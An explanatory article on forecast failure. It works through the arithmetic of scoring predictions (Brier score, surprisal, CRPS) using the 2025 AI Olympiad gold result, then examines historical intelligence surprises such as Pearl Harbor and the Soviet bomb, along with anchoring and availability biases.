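# Surprise and Forecast Failure in Expert Predictions of AI Capabilities

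## What counts as a failed forecast, and how is surprise measured?

Researchers who study forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) ask people what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, then compare the answers with what the systems can do when that date arrives. Several of the results they have recorded were ones that most forecasters had thought unlikely. Governments have recorded similar failures for much longer, including surprise attacks and weapons that a rival built years before the official estimate. One AI result from July 2025 illustrates most of the arithmetic needed to decide whether a forecast failed and how badly.

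The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems worth a total of 42 points. About 8% of contestants win gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and earned 35 points, a gold-medal score. IMO coordinators graded the solutions by the same criteria they apply to students, but did not validate the system that produced them. Two days earlier, OpenAI had claimed gold-level performance for its own model in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025).

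In 2022 a tournament asked forecasters when AI would win such a medal. Superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

### Who makes the forecasts

A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field in question. A superforecaster is someone whom researchers selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on short-term political questions. The label comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits that tournament with showing that systematic scoring can identify people and methods that beat the baselines. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024)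 cautions that superforecasters are defined by their measured accuracy and make up about 1.5% of a group that had volunteered. The label therefore reflects a record on a certain kind of question and doesn't depend on knowledge of machine learning.

Studies often add a sample of the general public for comparison. Forecasts also come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 45 cents implies a probability of roughly 45%. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* was a real-money contract of this type, and Manifold ran a similar market in play money. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has no trading and combines the probabilities its users state. AI systems have recently begun to forecast too, and *AI forecasting in 2026* places them above the public and below the best human forecasters.

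The usual way to summarize a group's forecasts in one figure is the median forecast, the middle value of the answers. A single extreme answer affects the median less than the mean. If three people say 1%, 2% and 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 14%.

For a date or a quantity, a forecaster should also give an interval. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) at one point had a median of April 2026 from 284 forecasters, with a 50% interval from February 2025 to March 2028. The forecasters together put a quarter of the probability before that interval and a quarter after it. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's gold-medal results in July 2025 fell inside the interval, but they did not settle the question because neither model was open-source.

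### Scoring a probability

The commonest score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", that is, stating whatever would earn a good mark instead of what they believed. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out, the Brier score is

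(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For the IMO medal:

- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.977² = 0.955
- Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.914² = 0.835

(Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles these figures and makes 2 the worst score. Published Brier scores use both conventions.)

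The score rewards honest forecasts. Suppose an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so shading the forecast in either direction makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. The score also rewards distinguishing occasions when the event is more likely from those when it is less likely. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The forecaster, who varied his probabilities, scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, whereas forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

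Surprisal measures the same miss in another unit. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ p

An event given a 50% probability has 1 bit of surprisal, the same as one coin landing heads, and an event given 25% has 2 bits. The superforecasters gave the IMO medal a 2.3% probability, so its surprisal for them was 5.4 bits, a little more than that of five heads in a row. The domain experts gave it 8.6%, which makes 3.5 bits. The difference of 1.9 bits means that the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

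Brier scores and surprisal can differ sharply when events are rare. If one forecaster gave 1% to something that then happened and another gave 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their surprisals are 6.6 and 10.0 bits. A forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite surprisal. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that this is a general property of the logarithmic score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) works through the difference for earthquakes, which are rare on any given day and dangerous to dismiss. On average, the Brier score gives the same penalty for overstating a small probability as for understating it by the same amount, while the logarithmic score penalizes understating it more. People who worry about dramatic AI developments mostly face the same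 problem as seismologists, so surprisal suits them better.

### One surprise and many

A 2.3% forecast can be sound even if the event happens. Events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, and if they never did, the forecaster's probabilities would be too high.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. It is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single outcome can't establish or refute it. Brier checked calibration by tabulating 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time, which fits reasonably well. When they gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so those forecasts were far too confident. Intervals can be tested the same way, since about half of all outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 50% intervals. Narrow intervals are more informative than wide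 ones, but according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), narrowness is useful only when the forecasts are also calibrated.

A single surprise is even weaker evidence of poor forecasting when it is singled out because it was surprising. The IMO question was one of 38 in the tournament with known outcomes, and people talk about it because its outcome was so unexpected. If each of 38 independent questions had one possible outcome with a 2.3% probability, the chance that at least one of those outcomes would occur is 1 − 0.977³⁸, or about 59%.

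A bet on the same event shows how little one outcome should move an observer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 about whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Treating the second figure as exactly 16%, Christiano calculated that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky 1 bit of credit, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability, and that no medal would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit. Christiano later conceded the bet. He had warned beforehand that such updates are slow and that a larger portfolio of bets would be better. A commenter objected that even doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too strong an update, since each man had spent so little time on the question.

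Many surprises in one direction suggest that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. A median has half the probability on either side, so outcomes should fall above a calibrated forecaster's medians about as often as below them. The chance that ten independent outcomes would all fall above is 1 in 1,024.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) states that the probabilities of several outcomes multiply, and so their surprisals add, only if the events are statistically independent. In 2022, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI models later reached on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), and 2.3% to a fourth outcome that also occurred. If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000, or 15 bits of surprise. If they tended to occur together, the joint probability could be as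 high as 2.3%, or 5.4 bits.

The true figure is somewhere in between, and probably well below 15 bits. The same frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are tested on most of the prominent benchmarks, and a better training method raises their scores on many of them at once. Two companies reached gold level at the same Olympiad, and OpenAI said in its announcement that its model had done so without a narrow, task-specific method. As an illustration, suppose that the errors on ten questions all correlate with one another at 0.5. The average of those ten errors then carries about as much information as the average of two independent ones. A run of underestimates on AI questions is still better evidence of a bias than the IMO result alone, but by less than the number of questions implies.

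### Wrong date, wrong size, unasked question

These calculations assume an agreed outcome, which can depend on how the question is worded. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano specified on the Manifold page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the system had to exist before the contest, work within 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and win without partial credit. He added that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if developers had had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

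Once the outcome is settled, a forecast can turn out to be wrong about the date because the forecasters expected the event at another time. For example, the tournament asked forecasters for the year of the IMO medal, and they placed most of their probability on years later than the actual one.

A forecast can also have the wrong size. Here the date is fixed and the quantity is off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an assessment by a research group that tracks AI trends, found median forecasts close to the mark on most benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Size errors run the other way too, as when the 2022 forecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. The Brier score needs a yes or a no, so statisticians score quantities with an extension of it, the continuous ranked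 probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and the bracketed term is 1 once x reaches y and 0 before that. In effect, the formula takes the Brier score for the question "will the result be x or less?" at every possible x and adds up the scores. A near miss gets a smaller penalty than a wide one. If a forecaster names a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result, so the Cybench median, treated as a single-number forecast, scores 20 points.

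How large a size error can get depends on the measure. Benchmark scores have a maximum, and a benchmark is saturated when the best models score near it. A forecast of 95% can then be too low by at most 5 points, however much the models improve. A model's time horizon does not have this limit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. When a measure grows by doubling, size and date errors can be converted into each other. If the forecast is two hours, the result is eight hours, and horizons double every six months, the forecast is too low by a factor of four, which is equivalent to predicting eight hours a year too late.

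The third failure is a development that has no forecast because nobody asked about it. If a forecaster gave an event 0% and it happened, the surprisal is infinite, but if nobody gave a probability, surprisal can't be calculated at all. A group can therefore have excellent scores on every question in a tournament that left out the most important event. Tournament design makes this more likely, because organisers need questions with clear terms and checkable answers, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* observes that real situations are messier than that. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that tournaments fit badly with extreme-stakes subjects, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky had this difficulty on a small scale when they disagreed about how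 fast AI would transform the world. Christiano thought that plenty of questions bore on that more directly than a mathematics contest did, but they could not pin down a disagreement on any of them, so they bet on the contest.

### Hindsight

Once people know an outcome, they see it as more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it distorts later judgements of who should have known. Forecasters in 2022 did not know that Google DeepMind's systems would score 28 points, a silver-medal result, in 2024, but in hindsight that score makes the gold medal look like the obvious next step. Even after the 2024 result, gold did not obviously follow, since those systems needed experts to translate the problems into formal language, took two to three days of computation, and worked quite differently from the model that won gold.

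Recording a probability with a date guards against hindsight. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score and left open whether one would that year. On 12 July, three days before the first exam, the Manifold market put the probability at 45%. The gold medal therefore had a surprisal of 1.2 bits for its traders, compared with 5.4 bits for the superforecasters of 2022, who had three years less evidence. Yudkowsky had committed only to "at least 16%", which at face value is odds of about five to one against, though he won the bet and might now be remembered as having predicted the result.

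## How did experts miss Pearl Harbor, the Soviet bomb and other military surprises?

Intelligence officers in the 1940s rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or a surprisal for most of their estimates. But they recorded their expectations in dated memoranda, which historians have since compared with the evidence the officers had at the time.

### Pearl Harbor, 1941

By late November 1941 the US government expected Japan to attack within days. On 27 November Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, sent his Pacific commanders a "war warning", reproduced in the National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018). He predicted a landing "against either the Philippines Thai or Kra peninsula or possibly Borneo". (The Kra Peninsula joins Thailand to Malaya.) The same day Stark and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, told President Roosevelt where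 Japan might attack if negotiations failed. The Joint Committee's *Memorandum for the President* (1941) lists the Burma Road, Thailand, Malaya, the Netherlands East Indies, the Philippines and the Soviet Union's Pacific provinces, but neither it nor the war warning mentions Hawaii.

On 7 December aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor and killed about 2,400 Americans. Within hours Japanese forces also bombed the Philippines and landed on the Kra Peninsula, and they reached Borneo later that month. The planners had therefore foreseen the war, its approximate date and most of its opening targets.

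The Americans had reasoned from the Japanese forces they could see. *The War Warning of November 27th*, part of the navy's 1945 Hewitt Inquiry, records testimony that the landing craft they had seen were of a type Japan could use only in the Far East. Admiral Royal Ingersoll, Stark's deputy, said the navy had no information of an aggressive move in any other direction. Admiral Richmond Turner, who drafted the warning, had noticed that Japanese naval radio traffic almost stopped between 20 and 25 November. He concluded that the fleet had put to sea, but he didn't know where it was going.

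Some evidence did point to Hawaii. In March 1941 two American commanders there, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous attack on the islands would come from carrier aircraft, perhaps at dawn. In October US codebreakers translated a message in which the Japanese government asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where the warships were in Pearl Harbor.

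The historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) why such clues had so little effect. She distinguished signals, which are clues to the real danger, from noise, the mass of clues that point elsewhere. Tokyo also asked its consulates in other ports about shipping, so the Honolulu request looked fairly routine. The History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other intelligence suggested an attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier false alarms had made officers less alert. The clues were also scattered among several agencies, and secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used them.

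Other historians of intelligence reply that there were too few signals. None of the Japanese messages that the Americans decoded before the attack named Pearl Harbor as a target, and the carriers kept radio silence. If these historians are right, better analysis of the intercepts would not have revealed the plan. But Martin and Bellinger had worked out how such an attack would be made without any intercepts, by asking what an enemy with carriers could do.

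In the CIA essay *Pearl Harbor*, Northridge blamed the surprise on a stereotype. Many Americans believed that the Japanese could only copy Western weapons and that their eyesight was too poor for combat flying, even though foreign officers who watched Japan's war in China had admired its infantry, its accurate artillery and its ability to move large forces over bad terrain. A military intelligence paper written at about the time of the attack predicted great fleet battles and mentioned that Japanese cruisers might raid shipping in the Gulf of Panama, but it left out any approach to Hawaii by Japanese surface ships.

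Northridge also describes a university professor who, on 5 December, predicted an attack on the United States, probably that weekend, with a diversionary raid on Hawaii. He had no access to secrets and relied on newspapers and his own observations of the Japanese army. This is a striking success, but Northridge chose it after the attack, and many other people were making predictions that week. At a conference on the Pacific the same weekend, diplomats, officers and regional specialists generally agreed that war was unlikely.

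Historians still dispute how to divide the blame between Washington and the commanders in Hawaii. The warning included an order to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment". Turner, who wrote it, expected the carriers to put to sea and scouting to begin. A senior officer in Hawaii could not recall having met the term "defensive deployment" before, and the fleet changed little beyond sending aircraft to Midway and Wake. Testimony also conflicts on whether Washington expected an attack on Hawaii. Turner said that he had expected some kind of attack there when he wrote the warning, while Stark said that he and his advisers generally had not. Turner explained that he left Hawaii out of the warning because he named only places where he expected a landing. He gave this explanation after the attack, and nothing in the message shows that he expected an attack on Hawaii.

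### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

After World War II, American officials wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin considers this much easier to forecast than artificial general intelligence, because it involved one adversary and one technology, which the Americans already knew how to build.

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for predicting when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. In October 1946, its analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, the CIA's director told President Truman in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found the 1953 date in a report issued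 five days before the test and believed that was the last time it appeared. Burr (2009) found the same date in an ORE paper of 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced the test.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the forecast was off by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the "earliest possible" date, which was ten months after the test. The most probable date was almost four years after it. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written that October, also compared the test only with the 1950 date. The forecast looks bad even by that comparison, because an "earliest possible" date, taken literally, gives an earlier test zero probability.

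Other forecasts, which Gordin and Steury collected, varied widely:

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 | about 2 years late |
| Leslie Groves, head of the US bomb project | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11–16 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about the end of 1947 | nearly 2 years early |
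| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 or later | over 2 years late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | by January 1951 | up to 16 months late |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years late |

Gordin observes that the people with the most access to secret information tended to give the latest dates for the Soviet bomb. He also warns that forecasters often meant different things by "having the bomb", which could refer to the basic knowledge, a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. This ambiguity allowed many of them to keep predicting "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

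ORE had little direct information, so its analysts projected from American, British and Canadian experience. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The first American test came 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which ORE called the "absolute lower limit".

The dates suggest a more limited criticism than Steury's conclusion that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946 and the test followed 32 months later, so the American pace was nearly right, but ORE's starting point was wrong. Gordin notes that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Americans did. ORE made its estimate worse by assuming that the Soviets would be much slower.

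The main reason for this assumption was the supply of uranium. Groves had secured 97% of the world's known supply, and ORE based its figures for Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was no plausible non-nuclear use for so much. The quantity implied that the Soviets might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

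At that rate, the uranium reserves ORE believed in would have run out in under four years. The analysts noticed the contradiction and decided that the Soviet programme must be going badly, when they could have concluded that there was more uranium. The Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals, although the analysts had no direct evidence of it. By July 1948 the CIA had accepted that its figure for the reserves was too low. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets would have by 1955, but did not change its forecast date for the first one.

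New intelligence could also push the estimate the wrong way. Early plutonium reactors needed a material to slow neutrons, and designers could choose heavy water or very pure graphite. By July 1949 the Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. A State Department official wrote in a covering note that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. He could not rule out graphite, but knew of "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviets were making or buying it. The Soviets had in fact chosen graphite because it was quicker. Igor Kurchatov, the head of their programme, told Stalin this in 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

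The same official had evidence of a finished Soviet plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. He suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract, "as we did during the war". This is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons and acts as one's own side would.

Americans also had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves consulted the companies that had built his plants. A DuPont official told him that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery in a Moscow ammonia plant "pound itself to death". A vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the Soviets didn't need such a plant for it. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought a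 plutonium plant would take them "at least four or five years" even if they had the basic plans, which was much closer to what happened.

Groves's practical objections were sound under normal conditions, and Gordin accepts that uranium shortages and ruined industry slowed the Soviets down. But Gordin thinks Groves failed to account for Stalin's power to take factories from occupied countries and put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's needs.

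Espionage also helped the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, passed them details of the bomb's design, yet as late as 1950 ORE assumed that spying had brought them no benefit. Burr's briefing estimates that the spying saved them a year or two. Without it, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before the predicted mid-1953, so the unknown spies account for at most about half of the error. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) describes separate Soviet teams that checked the stolen information, rather than simply copying it, because it might have been planted. By 1954 the CIA's *NIE 11-3A-54* credited the Soviets with independent research as well as espionage and German help. A RAND report quoted in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* suggested that people should have been surprised the bomb took so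 long.

Historians disagree about whether the Americans could have forecast the Soviet bomb much better. The usual defence is that the Soviet Union was closed to foreign intelligence. Houghton (2013) argues in *The Principal Uncertainty* that this does not fully explain the failure, because the United States had correctly judged the German bomb programme during the war and then dismantled the organisation that had done it. Steury points out that the Bitterfeld reports were detailed, timely and confirmed by aerial photographs. He also counts about 80 ORE estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb.

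### The V-2 rocket, 1943–44

British officials disagreed for more than a year about whether Germany could have a long-range rocket. In April 1943 Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, took charge of investigating reports of one. That June, aerial photographs of Peenemünde, a German test site on the Baltic, showed objects about 12 metres long that looked like rockets. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that they were dummies meant to distract attention from something else, perhaps a pilotless aircraft.

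The sceptics reasoned from British rockets, which burned cordite, a solid propellant. Solid propellant burns inside the rocket's casing, so the casing must be strong enough to withstand the pressure. British experts estimated that a cordite rocket able to reach London from France would weigh 60 to 100 tons because of the fuel and steel it needed. It would also have needed an enormous launcher, and nobody could find one.

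The German rocket burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps fed these from light tanks into a small combustion chamber, so only the chamber had to withstand high pressure. The V-2 weighed about 13 tons, carried a warhead of about one ton and took off from a small portable stand. The engineer Isaac Lubbock was testing a liquid-fuel rocket motor in England and told the British investigators that such a weapon was feasible.

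Officials who believed in the German rocket were also misled by assuming it resembled the rockets they knew. They reasoned that a rocket weighing 60 tons or more could presumably carry a huge warhead, so they considered figures of up to ten tons and planned for terrible casualties. They reached roughly correct figures only in the summer of 1944, after studying wreckage from a V-2 that had crashed in Sweden. On 7 September Sandys told reporters that the battle of London was over except possibly for a few last shots. The first V-2 hit the city the next day. More than 1,000 reached Britain, and they killed about 2,700 people.

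Cherwell's defenders can point out that the V-1, the pilotless aircraft he had suspected, arrived in June 1944, before the rocket. He also argued that a rocket would be an absurdly expensive way to deliver explosives, and many historians agree that the V-2 was a poor use of German resources. But he wrongly treated the expense as evidence that Germany would not build one.

### The T-34 tank, 1941

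When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its army expected mostly light, thinly armoured tanks like those the Soviets had sent to the Spanish Civil War. Its standard 37 mm anti-tank gun could destroy these. But the Soviets also had nearly 1,000 T-34s, with sloped armour, a powerful 76 mm gun and wide tracks that worked well in mud and snow. The 37 mm gun could rarely penetrate the T-34 from the front.

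The Germans had some warning before they invaded the Soviet Union. Their 37 mm gun had failed against the heaviest French and British tanks in 1940. General Heinz Guderian, a German tank commander, later recalled that Soviet officers who toured German tank factories in the spring of 1941 refused to believe that the Panzer IV was Germany's heaviest model. German ordnance officers suspected that the visitors had something better at home, but the army invaded with the guns it had. After T-34s inflicted heavy losses on a panzer division near Mtsensk in October, Guderian pressed for an investigation that led to a new German tank, the Panther.

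The T-34's importance in 1941 is less certain. Most descriptions of German shock come from generals who wrote after the war and had reason to blame their defeat on Soviet equipment. The Red Army lost over 2,000 T-34s that year, many because they broke down or had untrained crews, and few had radios. The Germans' larger misjudgement was to underestimate the number of Soviet divisions. In August Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that they had expected about 200 and had already counted 360.

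### October 1973

Before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range bombers and missiles to counter the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the conception". It was based on good intelligence about Egyptian thinking after the defeat of 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

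Late in 1972 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt decided to fight without waiting for the bombers. He planned a limited war in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the far side, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect it. This plan did not require Egypt to be able to defeat the Israeli air force before attacking.

In the autumn of 1973, Israeli officers saw the Egyptian army gather at the Suez Canal and took it for an annual exercise. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Israel in September, and the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria two days before the attack. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, still thought war unlikely. He had said the same in the spring, when the Israeli army prepared for an attack that never came, and being right had strengthened his reputation. Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian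 source, gave a clear warning the night before the war. Historians still argue over whether Marwan was loyal to Israel or a double agent who deliberately delayed the warning.

Once the fighting began, the Israelis were also surprised by how many Sagger missiles the Egyptian infantry used. They already knew about the Sagger, which a soldier could steer by wire to a tank up to 3 km away. The infantry also carried shorter-range rocket grenades. Since 1967 the Israelis had relied on tanks advancing quickly with little infantry or artillery, and a counterattack of this kind failed on 8 October with heavy losses. Some commentators declared the tank obsolete. Later studies attributed only a minority of Israeli tank losses to guided missiles, and Israeli units adapted their tactics within days.

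### The missile gap, 1957–61

After predicting the Soviet bomb too late, American analysts predicted a large Soviet missile force much too early. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, the R-7, in August 1957 and used the same rocket to launch the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. According to a US national intelligence estimate from August 1958, the Soviets had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 intercontinental missiles in service in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest.

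The analysts had good evidence that the R-7 missile worked but almost none about how many the Soviets were building. So they asked how many missiles Soviet industry could produce, and assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large force as early as possible, much as the US Air Force did. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Some evidence suggested that the Soviets did not have a large missile force. They stopped test flights for much of a year in 1958 and 1959, and American U-2 spy planes found no large deployment. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could have been elsewhere. Army and navy analysts argued for lower figures than the air force did. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

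Reconnaissance satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, soon covered far more of the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The 1958 forecast for that year was at least 20 times too high. The United States was well ahead of the Soviets, who, later research suggests, had only about four operational R-7 launch pads built for military use.

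The R-7 was a good rocket for space launches but a bad weapon, because it took many hours to prepare and needed huge, exposed launch sites served by rail. Khrushchev chose to build very few and wait for a better missile, so Soviet production capacity gave analysts little indication of how many missiles the Soviets would build.

Defenders of the 1958 estimate argue that it described what the Soviets "could" do, and that politicians turned this into a prediction. Critics reply that the agencies knew how readers would take the figures and that the air force stood to gain from high ones. The overestimate also did harm by helping to justify a rapid American build-up. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

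## Why do experts fix on familiar adversaries and familiar systems?

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, and SKMurphy (2018) reprints much of it. Schelling called the American failure "a supremely ordinary blunder". The government had expected Japan to attack somewhere, but thought so hard about the obvious moves that it did not hedge against the one Japan chose. He blamed a tendency among planners to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". As he described it, their reasoning amounts to this:

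1. We have not seriously considered a certain contingency.
2. What we have not considered looks strange.
3. What looks strange is improbable.
4. We need not seriously consider what is improbable.
5. So we need not seriously consider this contingency.

The argument starts from neglect and ends by justifying it, so planners who reason this way never find a reason to look again. Step 2 fairly describes how people react. The argument fails at step 3, because how strange an attack looks depends on what the planners have studied, while its probability depends on what the enemy wants and can do. The raid on Hawaii was not strange to the Japanese navy, which had been working on it for most of a year.

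Schelling added that the raid on Pearl Harbor was unlikely mainly because war with the United States was unlikely. If, for example, war had a 10% chance and Japan would begin 30% of such wars at Pearl Harbor, the raid had a 3% chance. Once war was nearly certain, the raid's chance would have risen to nearly 30%, but planners who had already dismissed it as improbable had no reason to recalculate.

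Step 4 also fails, even when planners have the probability right, because a small chance of losing a fleet can matter more than a large chance of losing an outpost. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies a Bayesian model to Pearl Harbor and finds that a warning could have been valuable even though each possible attack was fairly unlikely. In *Strategic Surprise*, Barnea (2025) makes a similar criticism of Israel's preparation for Hamas's attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Israeli officers thought an attack improbable because they believed Hamas was deterred, and they did not prepare for being wrong. But Barnea notes that they may also have underestimated the damage Hamas could do, in which case weighing the consequences would have helped them less.

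### Anchoring

Anchoring means starting from a salient value and adjusting too little away from it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

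People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The first few multiplications give a larger result in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little from their partial results.

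*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, suggests that intelligence analysts are likely to anchor on an earlier analysis of the same subject and adjust it as information arrives. The CIA's forecast of the Soviet bomb fits this description, because its "most probable" date stayed at mid-1953 even after the agency had raised its figure for Soviet uranium.

Anchoring may also make people too sure of their estimates. In the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside them about 30% of the time. This was apparently because people started from their best guess and did not move far enough in either direction.

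The same habit leads people to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most subjects preferred a bet with a 50% chance of winning to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, each with a 10% chance. The second bet wins 52% of the time. A military planner who dismisses unlikely contingencies one at a time makes the same mistake and will be surprised fairly often.

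### Availability

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. They asked people how many different committees of a given size could be formed from a group of ten. The correct number is 45 for both committees of two and committees of eight, since every choice of two members leaves out a different eight. But the median answer was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight, because small committees are easier to imagine.

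A planner who has spent years studying amphibious landings can likewise imagine many landings but few carrier raids. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may grossly underestimate a risk if some of the dangers "simply do not come to mind". People also tend not to notice what is missing, according to the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), so an incomplete list of dangers can seem complete.

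Availability is usually a good guide to how common something is, because people tend to remember common things more easily than rare ones. It misleads them when something else, such as training or a recent war, has made certain examples easy to recall.

### Mirror-imaging

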